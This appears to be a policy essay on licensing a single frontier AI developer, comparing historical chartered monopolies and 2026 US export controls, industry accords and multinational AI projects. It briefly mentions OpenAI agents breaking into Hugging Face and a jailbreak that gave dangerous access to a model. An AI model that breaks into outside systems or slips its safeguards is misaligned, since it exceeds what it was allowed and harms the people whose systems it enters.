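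The East India Company's monopoly ended when other businesses organised against it. Merchants and manufacturers in Liverpool, Glasgow, Manchester and other towns petitioned Parliament, which opened most trade with India in 1813. In 1833 Parliament ended the China monopoly and closed the company's trading business. Its shareholders received a guaranteed annual dividend of 10.5%, paid from Indian taxes.

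Stigler's theory explains the company's survival better than its defeat. The merchants the company excluded had more at stake than scattered consumers with £1 each to lose, and they could afford to campaign for years. An exclusive AI licence would also exclude businesses, but if the ban worked, few of them would have the money or staff of an existing frontier developer. Large corporate customers and foreign governments would be more likely opponents. The company's monopoly also lasted unusually long. England's Royal African Company, which had its own charter, lost its monopoly in 1698 after 26 years.

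### AI companies' influence on the rules

AI companies already spend heavily on American politics. Their disclosures to Congress show that OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025, and Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent about $26 million.

Campaign spending is larger. In August 2025, investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political group that supports light national regulation, with more than $100 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safety rules. If only one of these companies received a licence, it would have a clearer reason to donate to politicians, and the other would have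 less reason, and eventually less money, to oppose the licence.

This spending shows an attempt to influence policy but doesn't establish that the attempt succeeded. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to a group that supports President Trump, but the administration still delayed an OpenAI model in 2026.

There is little research on how much AI companies' influence changes the rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen said companies exert influence by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These are informed opinions and do not measure how much any rule changed. In 2023 *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had asked European officials not to treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. The EU's AI Act did not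 classify it that way, but it did impose separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models.

The American executive order of June 2026 on new AI models is a similar case. Trump rejected a draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. He reportedly did so after David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, raised concerns. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the order he signed on 2 June as scaled back, and the law firm Pillsbury notes reports that it was edited to meet industry concerns. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), however, describes the two versions as nearly identical. The industry's allies could evidently delay the order, but it is less clear that they changed much of it.

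### The charge that "pacing" means a cartel

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies and the government to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow development so that safety work can keep up. He wanted all American frontier companies to be regulated and to have independent evaluators permanently stationed inside them. He also asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety.

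The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that this would protect established companies. They are losing money because each has to match the others' spending on new models. If they all slowed down together, they could spend less without fear of a rival overtaking them. New companies would struggle to pay for compliance, and an agreement with China could restrain the cheap open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's.

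The article compares Amodei's plan to the National Recovery Administration, a New Deal agency that let American industries write their own codes of competition. Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, had earlier proposed trade associations for companies with at least 50 employees. The article also cites railway cartels that lobbied for published rates, which made it easy to catch a member offering secret discounts. Inspections to check that AI companies were keeping their safety commitments could similarly expose a company that broke with the others.

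Amodei can reply that his waiver would cover safety, not prices or customers, and that he wants the law to bind every frontier company, including unwilling ones. If a public regulator sets the pace, the companies do not control it. A financial motive also does not make the danger imaginary, since OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face.

But pacing would require companies to discuss how quickly to develop products as well as exchange safety research, and customers benefit when companies compete on speed. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls, and they settled by promising to stop. A waiver that let AI companies share test results but not release dates or training plans would carry less risk, although it would also do less to slow them down.

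An exclusive licence would legally protect one company from competitors. The American Conservative fears that several companies would arrange such protection for themselves. Supporters of a licensed monopoly want the protection so that the licensee can pause development, but the licensee could also cut spending on safety unless its licence prohibited that.

The article raises a separate worry about who pays evaluators. It says that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, gets part of its money from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The article also says Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Under a monopoly, every specialist in auditing frontier developers would depend on one domestic client,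 unless the licensor chose and paid the auditors.

### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed with Trump on 29 September leaves most of the control with the companies. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes four layers of oversight: a company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the system.

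CNA reports that the companies are to hire auditors, form the internal teams and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December 2026. They also "will aim" to have each board committee meet to review compliance by 31 January 2027, when their minimum standards are due.

Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. A later article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that nobody has said which agency will judge whether companies comply or what would count as a failure.

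That agency might be the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that he had just met the companies' leaders. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. But according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing published by early October gave the group a role in enforcing the accord.

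The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael will build a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents. The leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The government would still learn about most problems from the companies.

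Clayton has pointed to finance as a model because regulators there developed risk models with the industry. In one such arrangement, begun in 2004, the SEC let large investment banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, in return for voluntary supervision. Within months of Bear Stearns' near-collapse in 2008, none of the five banks in the programme was still an independent investment bank. The SEC's chairman ended the programme that September and said voluntary regulation did not work.

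### How officials held back models in June and July 2026

Under the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the voluntary system covered. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they would choose together with the government.

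Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, subject to export controls. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use them, even a foreign employee in its own offices. According to Gizmodo, it had less than 90 minutes to comply. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that night that the company had shut off both models for everybody because it could not separate foreign users from Americans in that time.

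Officials relied on existing export rules, which let the Commerce Department notify a company by letter that a particular product needs a licence. Those rules may not apply, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, because the law does not settle whether a company exports something when it answers a foreigner's prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. Members of Congress also described it as a significant new use of the power in an 18 June letter to the department, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

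On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked for the restriction and knew who the partners were. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that he did not object to extensive safety testing, but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

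Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of Fable, Mythos and future models, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

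The system was still voluntary under the executive order, but within five weeks of Trump signing it, two companies had waited for official approval before selling their best models widely. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) warns that the terms that ended the dispute deserve close attention because the commitments about future models outlast the controls.

### Security needs and political control

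The administration did have a security reason. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, reports that Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that gave users dangerous access to Mythos 5. The White House worried that China might use the jailbreak. If that was right, a long public procedure could have given attackers weeks to exploit it.

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the same standard would stop almost every new model from any developer. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right. Lutnick's letter cited export rules but did not mention cybersecurity. Jeffrey Kessler, the responsible undersecretary, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

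Officials learned of the weakness from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells it computing power but also develops competing models. Amazon had the skill to find the weakness and little reason to hide it. Under a monopoly, the licensee's cloud supplier might still report such a problem, but competing model developers would no longer be looking for one.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, objects to the president having this power without published rules. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. A president could secretly give one party's campaign early access to a new model, or delay one company's model while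 approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. The think tank also distrusts the administration's motives because of Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon.

The Cato Institute reaches a similar view from the other side of politics. It objects that officials can stop a release without meeting any fixed test or publishing reasons. Michael has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Cato fears officials could use such threats against AI companies whose models give answers the officials dislike, even though the Constitution protects much of what people say and read through AI.

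Neither organisation shows that officials used the June controls to reward a friend or suppress an opinion. The episode is evidence that officials could have done so, and that the companies thought it wiser to cooperate than to fight. The episode was also limited, because the government reversed its decision within three weeks and Anthropic's customers could use models from OpenAI or Google in the meantime.

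An 18-day suspension of an exclusive licence would cut off every lawful domestic source of frontier AI. Officials would therefore hesitate to suspend the licensee, but they could still delay one model, drop a customer from an approved list or ask for different answers on a political subject. The licensee would find it hard to resist this smaller political pressure, because it could not move its business to another licensor.

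### Safeguards and their record

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to override him. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process written into law.

English monarchs used to reward courtiers with exclusive rights to sell everyday goods, and in 1624 Parliament passed the Statute of Monopolies to stop this. The statute exempted corporations, so in the 1630s Charles I granted a soap monopoly to a new corporation, which paid him a duty on every ton it sold. An AI statute could leave a similar gap if it let officials act in the "national interest" without defining the term, as the law that created COMSAT did. A classified test like the one in the executive order would also make it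 hard for a developer to prove that officials had misapplied the criteria.

Court review needs a law that permits it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional or went beyond the Act, but it could not have made the usual argument that an agency had acted arbitrarily. Courts can also be slow. An appeals court overruled American regulators over the Hush-A-Phone eight years after its maker complained, by which time an AI model would be long obsolete.

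When a fixed term ends, the licensor can change its mind without proving misconduct. Parliament reviewed the East India Company's privileges every twenty years from 1793, and it used the reviews of 1813 and 1833 to open the trade. Ministers could also demand money at each review, and the company had a deadline for its lobbying. A five-year term would suit AI better, but the licensee would have little reason to buy chips in the fourth year unless its successor had to buy those chips from it at a fair price.

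The economist Harold Demsetz suggested in 1968 that companies could bid for a monopoly by offering customers the lowest price, which would give the public some of the benefits of competition. Oliver Williamson tested the idea by studying a cable television franchise that Oakland, California, awarded in 1970. The winner had offered a basic service for about half the price of the next bid, but it ran late and over budget, and the city renegotiated the contract instead of starting again. By the end of the 1980s American cities had made more than 3,500 decisions on renewing cable franchises, and Mark Zupan found only seven in which the city replaced the existing company.

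Britain's National Lottery is closer to an exclusive AI licence, because one company runs it nationwide for a fixed term. Camelot won the first licence in 1994. When the regulator decided in 2000 to negotiate only with a rival bidder, Camelot sued, won the case within a month and then won the new licence. It lost a competition for the licence in 2022 and sued again. The winner, Allwyn, bought Camelot's lottery business before taking over in 2024, so much of the same organisation stayed in place under the new licensee.

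Rebidding would be harder for frontier AI. After five years of exclusivity, no other company in the country would have lawfully trained a frontier model. A new licensee would need the old one's weights, data centres and many of its researchers, who could refuse to move.

A licensor can make its threat to revoke more believable by preparing to run the service itself. In 2009 the company operating trains on Britain's East Coast main line refused to keep funding its losses. The government took over the franchise, keeping the trains and most of the staff, and a state-owned operator ran the service until 2015. To do the same with an AI licensee, the licensor would need a legal right to take over the licensee's weights, chips and customer contracts at a price agreed in advance, and enough experts of its own to run a frontier model from the first day.

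## Whether regions and member states would divide the monopoly

A licensor can take over a failing licensee's data centres only if it can reach them, and their location depends partly on politics. A monopoly needs supporters in legislatures or allied governments, and those supporters usually want sites, jobs and contracts at home. Each concession can raise costs, and can also leave the monopoly dependent on one region or country, which can then demand more.

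How much a supporter can demand to stay depends on the cost of replacing it. Suppose five governments share a project that costs $50 billion and is worth $80 billion to them, a gain of $30 billion. If the project needs all five, each could demand nearly the whole $30 billion, and their demands would total nearly $150 billion. If the others could replace any member for $2 billion, no member could demand much more than that.

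Refusing to share the work is risky too. In the late 1980s, 25 American states competed to host the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator. After Texas won in 1988, members of Congress from the losing states had less reason to defend the project, and Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. The loss of those supporters was only one cause, since the project's estimated cost had also more than doubled.

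### Seville and Cádiz

From 1503 the Spanish Crown sent almost all trade with its American colonies through Seville, where it could tax and guard the ships. The merchants' guild there, the Consulado, dates from 1543. According to Bartolomei (2024), in *The Sharing of the Profits of the Carrera de Indias*, the guild could at first only represent merchants and settle their disputes, but it gained further privileges by giving the Crown money.

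Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in two armed fleets. Lamikiz (2024) explains in *The fiscal transformation of the Spanish Carrera de Indias* that each fleet was meant to sail every year, but by the later seventeenth century they left only every two or three years. The long gaps kept European goods scarce in America and prices high, which suited merchants who had cargo on board.

Fraud grew as well. Lamikiz cites estimates that merchants hid about 15% of the silver on returning fleets in the 1620s, regularly more than half after that, and 66% in 1659. He blames the guild less than the Crown, which repeatedly seized merchants' silver to pay for wars, so they stopped declaring it. The tax that paid for the armed escort then fell on a smaller declared cargo, and its rate rose from 6% in 1627 to 99% in 1653, which gave merchants another reason to cheat. In 1660 the Crown stopped requiring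 merchants to register returning goods, and Lamikiz thinks fraud did much less harm afterwards.

Most of this hidden silver still travelled on the official fleets, so hiding it cost the Crown revenue but didn't break the monopoly. Foreigners broke the monopoly by trading directly with the colonies, often from bases such as Jamaica and Curaçao. Bartolomei thinks historians have exaggerated the extent of this smuggling in the late eighteenth century, at least in Mexico and Peru.

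By then three groups shared the profits. The guild's merchants dominated the Atlantic crossing, foreign merchants in Cádiz handled most of the port's trade with the rest of Europe, and merchants in Mexico City and Lima controlled sales inland. Each group tried to keep the others out of its part of the trade. From 1743 the Spanish-born sons of foreigners could legally trade with America, but the guild refused to register two brothers of French descent because they were still in business with their father.

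Spanish regions also fought over the monopoly. Cádiz replaced Seville as the fleets' base in 1680 and became the guild's home in 1717. The Crown then made exceptions for other regions, chartering a Basque company to trade with Venezuela in 1728 and a Catalan one for several Caribbean islands in 1755. Reforms in 1765 and 1778 opened much of the trade to other Spanish ports.

Even so, Cádiz kept about three-quarters of Spain's exports to America for the rest of the century, because its merchants had the contacts, credit and experience. The guild continued to resist the end of the old system until 1824, according to *The Last Battle of the Consulado of Cadiz* (2025). A region that already had an AI licensee's researchers, power lines and data centres might likewise keep most of the work after other regions won a legal right to share it.

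Spain's system lasted more than 250 years, so a monopoly confined to one place can survive. But the king of Spain did not need Barcelona's consent, whereas an international AI project would need its members to join and keep funding it.

### Geographic return at the European Space Agency

The European Space Agency (ESA) shares out work by formula. Its members pay for joint programmes, and ESA tries to give each country's companies contracts in proportion to what the country paid. It measures this with a return coefficient:

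return coefficient = share of contracts / share of payments

A country that pays 5% of the cost and receives 4% of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.8. ESA aims for 1 and gives technologically advanced work extra weight. The Canadian Space Agency's *Evaluation of the European Space Agency Contribution Program* tracks Canada's coefficient both overall and by field. A government can therefore get its money back overall and still complain about its share of a particular technology.

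The rule has often forced main contractors to choose subcontractors from a specific country, according to SatNews' *Forrester's Digest* (2024). The cost is hard to measure, because nobody knows what the excluded companies would have charged. Defence economists use a rule of thumb that the total cost of a jointly developed weapon rises with the square root of the number of partners. Nine countries would then spend three times as much in total as one country working alone, but each would pay only a third of what it would have paid alone, so governments may accept the waste. This rule of thumb comes from projects such as fighter aircraft and is at best a rough guide to ESA's costs.

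ESA's Ariane 6 rocket shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of geographic return. Companies in 13 countries helped to build the rocket, and it first flew in 2024, four years late. The pandemic and ordinary technical problems contributed to the delay, and geographic return may have too.

Supporters answer that governments would pay less without the rule. Eurospace's *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return* credits the rule with building Europe's space industry and calls it a guarantee of public funding that would be hard to replace. Eurospace represents companies that receive those contracts, but governments do justify their payments by the jobs and economic returns they bring. ESA estimates that the €16.9 billion its members pledged in 2022 supports nearly 33,000 jobs a year. A UK government evaluation gives a direct return of £7.49 for each £1 spent, although its totals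 of £7.0 billion in benefits and £2.4 billion in costs imply about £2.90.

None of this shows how many ESA members would leave if the geo-return rule ended, and the members are unwilling to find out. In December 2024 a review team recommended keeping the rule but making it simpler and more flexible, the journalist Peter de Selding reported in *ESA*. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as "Fundamental"* adds that ESA suggested relaxing it further for critical programmes, such as a competition to develop new European rockets.

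In that competition, ESA shortlisted five companies in 2025 and then asked governments for money. Most of the money still came from the companies' home countries: Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom.

### Intelsat's rule

Under its interim agreements of 1964, Intelsat chose between bids on quality, price and delivery, and spread work among members in rough proportion to their stakes only when bids were comparable. Under the permanent agreements, members' stakes no longer broke ties, and Intelsat was to choose the tied bid that would do most for worldwide competition.

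American companies led the construction of Intelsat's first six generations of satellites. This disappointed European governments that wanted satellite industries of their own, and they funded those industries separately through ESA and its predecessors. But they stayed in Intelsat because it gave them telephone circuits they needed and a return on their investment.

An AI licensee could also reward its members without contracts, by giving them all cheap access to the best models and a share of the profits. It might then be able to put its data centres wherever they were cheapest. That would be harder if member governments feared losing access in a dispute, because they would want some of the machines on their own territory.

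### How middle powers would share the work

Several writers want countries other than the United States and China to build frontier AI together. Their plans would add a competitor instead of creating a monopoly, but the members would still have to agree on how to divide the work.

*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI company modelled on the European aircraft maker. At Airbus, France specialises in avionics and final assembly, Germany in fuselages, the UK in wings and Spain in tails. In the AI company, each country would contribute at least one company or laboratory already strong in some part of the field. The partners would share pre-training, compute and one API, and each would adapt the models to its own language and run them locally.

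Tan and colleagues worry that governments will favour national companies over good products. They would start with four laboratories instead of twenty, let the division of work change, and allow "no permanent national quotas for contributions". Yet a promise of at least one participant from each country is a small quota. Once a city has a role, its workers and politicians will defend that role. Airbus's national specialities, for example, have lasted for decades.

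Dividing work can go badly wrong. In the 2000s, engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse designed parts of the Airbus A380 with different versions of the same software, and the wiring did not fit. Airbus's parent company expected the resulting delays to cut its profits by €4.8 billion by 2010. Airbus survived and became Boeing's equal, but a frontier developer has less time to recover because its models go out of date within months.

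*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes fewer main sites than member countries. It argues that researchers need to work in large groups and that compute still performs slightly better when concentrated. Countries without a main site could contribute money, data or equipment and receive licences to use the models. This is closer to Intelsat's approach than to ESA's.

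Abecassis and colleagues also argue that members with different interests would find it harder to withhold a model from the world than a single government would. That would help customers but could weaken a licensed monopoly. A member that wanted a model released could obstruct a safety pause or share its access with outsiders.

Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates the cost of keeping such a coalition together. He wrote after the American government's action against Anthropic's Fable 5 had cut off foreign users as well. His project would begin with the European Union, Canada and Australia and cost about $500 billion over four years. Of this, $275–300 billion would go to compute, $65 billion to staff, and $80 billion to buying off domestic opposition through payments to regions that host data centres, subsidised electricity for industry and cash for people harmed by AI.

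That is 16% of the budget, and it is Leicht's guess. It leaves out some of the cost of sharing, because he expects to add host countries whose treasuries want the investment at home. He would also spread the company's offices over several cities, partly so that no single government had too much hold over it.

Leicht worries most that members will leave. The United States could offer one of them new data centres and an exemption from export controls, and he doubts that Britain, for example, would refuse. He would make members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, and a member that left early would not get its contribution back. This would discourage members from leaving, but it may also make governments reluctant to join. Leicht doubts that they will find the money.

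### What host regions can demand

Regions have the least bargaining power before a project's sites are chosen. In 2025 the European Commission asked who wanted to host one of up to five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. It received 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. With so many candidates, no region could insist on generous terms.

Satisfying them all would be slow. The Commission announced the plan in February 2025 and had not opened formal bidding by the end of that year. Elon Musk's xAI says it built a data centre with the same number of chips in Memphis in 122 days, but it did not need a new law or the agreement of 27 governments. Governments can move quickly in an emergency. Leicht points out that Germany built terminals for imported gas within 10 months in 2022.

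The host government's bargaining position improves once a data centre is built. The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern in 1971 for mines and oil wells. A company can threaten to go elsewhere until it has spent its money, but afterwards the government can raise taxes or change the terms. A data centre is less vulnerable than a mine or an oil well because its chips need replacing within a few years. A host that broke its agreement would keep the building and the power supply but might not get new chips.

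The Gulf agreements give both sides this kind of leverage. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates promised to finance American data centres at least as large, and the campus's chips still needed American export licences. In November the Commerce Department let the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. By approving chips in batches, the US could stop supplying a host that caused trouble.

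But the campus would eventually be almost as large as Leicht's entire project, which he thinks would need 5 to 6 gigawatts. A licensee that relied on one site of that size could not move quickly if the host changed its mind.

Regions within a country can also obstruct a licensee. Texas had attracted data centres with tax exemptions, but in August 2026 it paused data-centre connections. A 2025 law already lets its grid operator cut power to large new data centres in an emergency. Congress could override such decisions for a federal licensee, but members from the affected states would resist. A licensee with spare capacity in other states would be less affected by a pause in Texas, so spreading out its data centres somewhat reduces a region's leverage. But spreading them too widely creates more places where a local dispute can interrupt the work.

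### Whether spreading the project would prevent a seizure

MacAskill's plan, written for Forethought, would spread data centres across countries to stop the United States, which would host half the compute, from taking over the whole project. He accepts that involving more countries could make the project harder to secure.

Spreading the licensee's compute across countries gives limited protection by itself, because it restrains the smaller hosts much more than the largest one. In the earlier example, a licensee with ten times the compute of its nearest rival had a 12-month lead. If the United States seized half of that compute, it would still have five times as much as the rival and a lead of more than 8 months. A founder that seized a tenth would only match the rival.

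The draft treaty also requires only that the other half be on the territory "of a Founding Member country or countries", so one country could host all of it. Cheap electricity might be a reason to choose a single host, but this second country would then have nearly as much power to seize the project as the first.

The kill switches matter more, and their value depends on how many founders must agree to use them. MacAskill appears to let any one founder stop the data centres. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of the eight founders other than the United States has a 2% chance each year of stopping the work by mistake or to win an unrelated dispute, and a 70% chance of trying to stop it if the United States seized the project.

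| Founders needed to stop the work | Chance of an unjustified stop each year | Chance of stopping a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 15% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 of 8 | 0.04% | 99% |
| 6 of 8 | Almost zero | 55% |

Requiring three founders to agree before the work stops would remove most of the risk that one government could extract concessions by threatening to stop it, while keeping most of the protection. But the table assumes that the founders decide independently. The United States could threaten several of them at once or, as Leicht fears, offer them separate deals. A false report of a seizure could also lead several founders to stop the work.

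The switches also have to work in buildings that American soldiers could enter. A switch that sent a shutdown command might fail if somebody cut the cable. Chips that ran only while they received regular coded permission, as in Bostrom's version, would be harder to defeat, but a network fault could also stop them.

Sharing the monopoly would also cause delay. If negotiations over sites took six months, they would use up half of a 12-month lead, and so half the time the project could pause without losing that lead. The founders could avoid some of this delay by separating the right to stop the project from the right to host it. For example, nine governments could hold switches to shut down data centres in three countries. The six without a data centre would have a check on the others, but they would have no machines to keep if the partnership broke up, and no construction jobs to show their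 voters.

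## Whether the licensee would depend on subsidy and military orders

Wherever its data centres were, an exclusive licensee would sign long contracts for chips and power before it knew what its models would earn. If customers then paid too little to cover those contracts, the licensor would have to make up the difference or risk losing its only supplier.

### How a licensee comes to need the state

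A licensee's largest costs would stay the same if its sales fell. Companies that build data centres borrow heavily, so they want AI developers to commit to paying for the machines for years, whether or not they use them. The developers' own customers make no such commitment, and many pay only for what they use. Anthropic told investors that growing more slowly than it expected could leave it short of cash and more likely to default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

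Supporters of a licensed monopoly want the licensor to be able to stop development, which creates a further risk for the licensee. If the licensor ordered a stop, the licensee would lose income but still owe rent. It could reasonably ask for compensation, since the government had caused the loss.

The government would find it hard to refuse to rescue the licensee if it had no other supplier, as Parliament found when it rescued the East India Company in 1773. The economist János Kornai said that a company has a "soft budget constraint" when it expects the state to cover its losses. Such a company takes risks that others would avoid. Suppose the licensee is considering a $40 billion data centre that has an even chance of earning $60 billion or nothing. On average the project loses $10 billion. But if the government covered the loss, shareholders would gain $20 billion half the time and lose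 nothing the other half.

State support would also weaken the threat to revoke the licence. A government that had lent the licensee $30 billion might lose most of the loan if it closed the company.

A licensee that is short of money also has reason to build what the government wants to buy. It might spend $2 billion on a product for small businesses that has an even chance of bringing in $5 billion or nothing, for an average profit of $500 million. Or it might spend $2 billion on a system for which the defence ministry would pay the cost plus 10%, for a certain profit of $200 million. A rich company would choose the first project, but one that could not survive a $2 billion loss would choose the second.

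### United Launch Alliance

In the 1990s the US Air Force helped Boeing and Lockheed Martin develop two new families of rockets, the Delta IV and the Atlas V. The Air Force expected commercial satellite operators to buy many of the launches and so pay much of the fixed cost. By 2002, when both rockets first flew, several companies that had planned large satellite networks had gone bankrupt or scaled back, and cheaper foreign rockets were taking much of the remaining business.

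The two companies merged their government launch businesses in 2006 to form United Launch Alliance (ULA). Defense Industry Daily's *The Rockets’ Red Ink* suggests that the Air Force's programme may have forced the merger. The Federal Trade Commission thought the merger would harm competition but allowed it, with conditions, because the Defense Department said it would make access to space more reliable.

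ULA then had almost all US military launches to itself. SpaceNews reported that the Air Force paid it under two sets of contracts, one for launches and one for maintaining the ability to launch. The second set covered such things as launch pads and engineers, and cost very roughly $1 billion a year. GAO found that the Defense Department had little insight into what the launches really cost. Senators heard at a March 2014 hearing that the Air Force's budget for an average of six launches a year had grown by 60% since 2011.

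In December 2013 the Defense Department committed to buying 35 booster cores, the main stages of the rockets, from ULA over five years, hoping that steady orders would reduce the price. It also planned to let newly certified companies compete for up to 14 launches, according to GAO's *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle* (2014).

SpaceX sued in April 2014 to open more Air Force launches to competition. It settled in January 2015, when the Air Force agreed to do so, and the Air Force certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket that May.

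The capability payments still favoured ULA. If ULA received $1 billion a year and made eight launches, the payments were worth $125 million a launch, which it could leave out of its price. SpaceX had to cover all its costs from its launch prices. According to Defense Daily's *DoD Determining Changes To ULA’s EELV Launch Capability Contract*, General John Hyten, who ran Air Force Space Command, told Congress in March 2015, "I don't think you can have fair competition with that contract in place". Making SpaceX bid under the same two-part arrangement might not have helped, because GAO had warned that the accounting could burden new companies.

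SpaceX won the first competitive contract, for a navigation satellite, in April 2016. Its price was $82.7 million, which officials put about 40% below their earlier estimates. ULA had not bid. The Air Force later phased out the capability payments, and in 2025 the Space Force divided nearly $14 billion of launches among three companies. Defense Daily's *SpaceX, ULA, Blue Origin Receive NSSL Contracts* gives ceilings of more than $5.9 billion for SpaceX and more than $5.3 billion for ULA, with the rest for Blue Origin. Despite its years as a protected supplier, ULA had also found a large commercial customer in Amazon, which ordered 38 launches of ULA's new rocket in 2022.

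### USEC and Centrus

The US government had a monopoly on enriching uranium in the United States from the Second World War until the 1990s. In 1993 it transferred the business to a state-owned company, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), and in July 1998 it sold USEC to investors. The Treasury received about $1.9 billion.

USEC ran the only two uranium enrichment plants in the United States. It was also the US government's sole agent for buying uranium that Russia had taken from dismantled nuclear warheads and diluted for use in power stations. But American power companies could also buy enriched uranium from Europe. USEC's plants used a method from the 1940s that needed about 50 times as much electricity as the centrifuges of its European competitor, Urenco.

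In 1999 USEC said it was losing money on the Russian uranium, asked the government for about $200 million and threatened to give up its role in the warhead agreement. The government did not pay, and USEC kept the role. At privatisation the company had promised to keep both plants open until 2005, but it could close one if its credit rating fell below investment grade. The rating fell below that level in February 2000, and USEC stopped enriching uranium in Ohio the following year. A licensor that wrote a similar exception into an AI licence would lose its protection just when the licensee was weakest.

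USEC planned to replace its old plants with centrifuges and applied for a $2 billion federal loan guarantee in 2008. The Energy Department never granted it, but later paid for most of a smaller research programme. In 2012 the department supplied depleted uranium so that the old Kentucky plant could run for another year. The plant stopped in 2013, after the Fukushima nuclear accident reduced world demand. The Russian agreement ended that December. USEC filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged in September as Centrus Energy.

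The bankruptcy wiped out most of the shareholders' investment, but the company kept supplying customers. An AI licensor could likewise let shareholders and lenders take losses while the licensee's models kept running, but it would have to arrange enough money for electricity and staff in the meantime.

Military needs kept Centrus in business. Urenco opened a plant in New Mexico in 2010, but international agreements restrict its technology to peaceful uses. The United States needs enriched uranium to make tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons, and officials wanted an American technology for that, so the Energy Department continued to fund Centrus's centrifuges. In January 2026 the department awarded $900 million each to Centrus, the French company Orano and the American startup General Matter, so it no longer relied on one supplier for its enrichment programme.

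### Monopoly and thin demand

The Air Force began paying for ULA's launch capability largely because too few customers were buying launches, so ULA's experience doesn't show that a sole supplier will always come to depend on public money. Annual fixed costs of $1 billion add $125 million to each launch at eight launches a year, but would add only $25 million at 40, which ULA might have covered from its ordinary prices.

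Monopoly did raise the price further. The Air Force was not buying many more launches in 2016 than in 2013, yet it paid less once a second company could bid. The 40% saving doesn't measure the effect of competition alone, because part of it came from SpaceX's cheaper rocket, although the Air Force could not have bought that rocket without competition.

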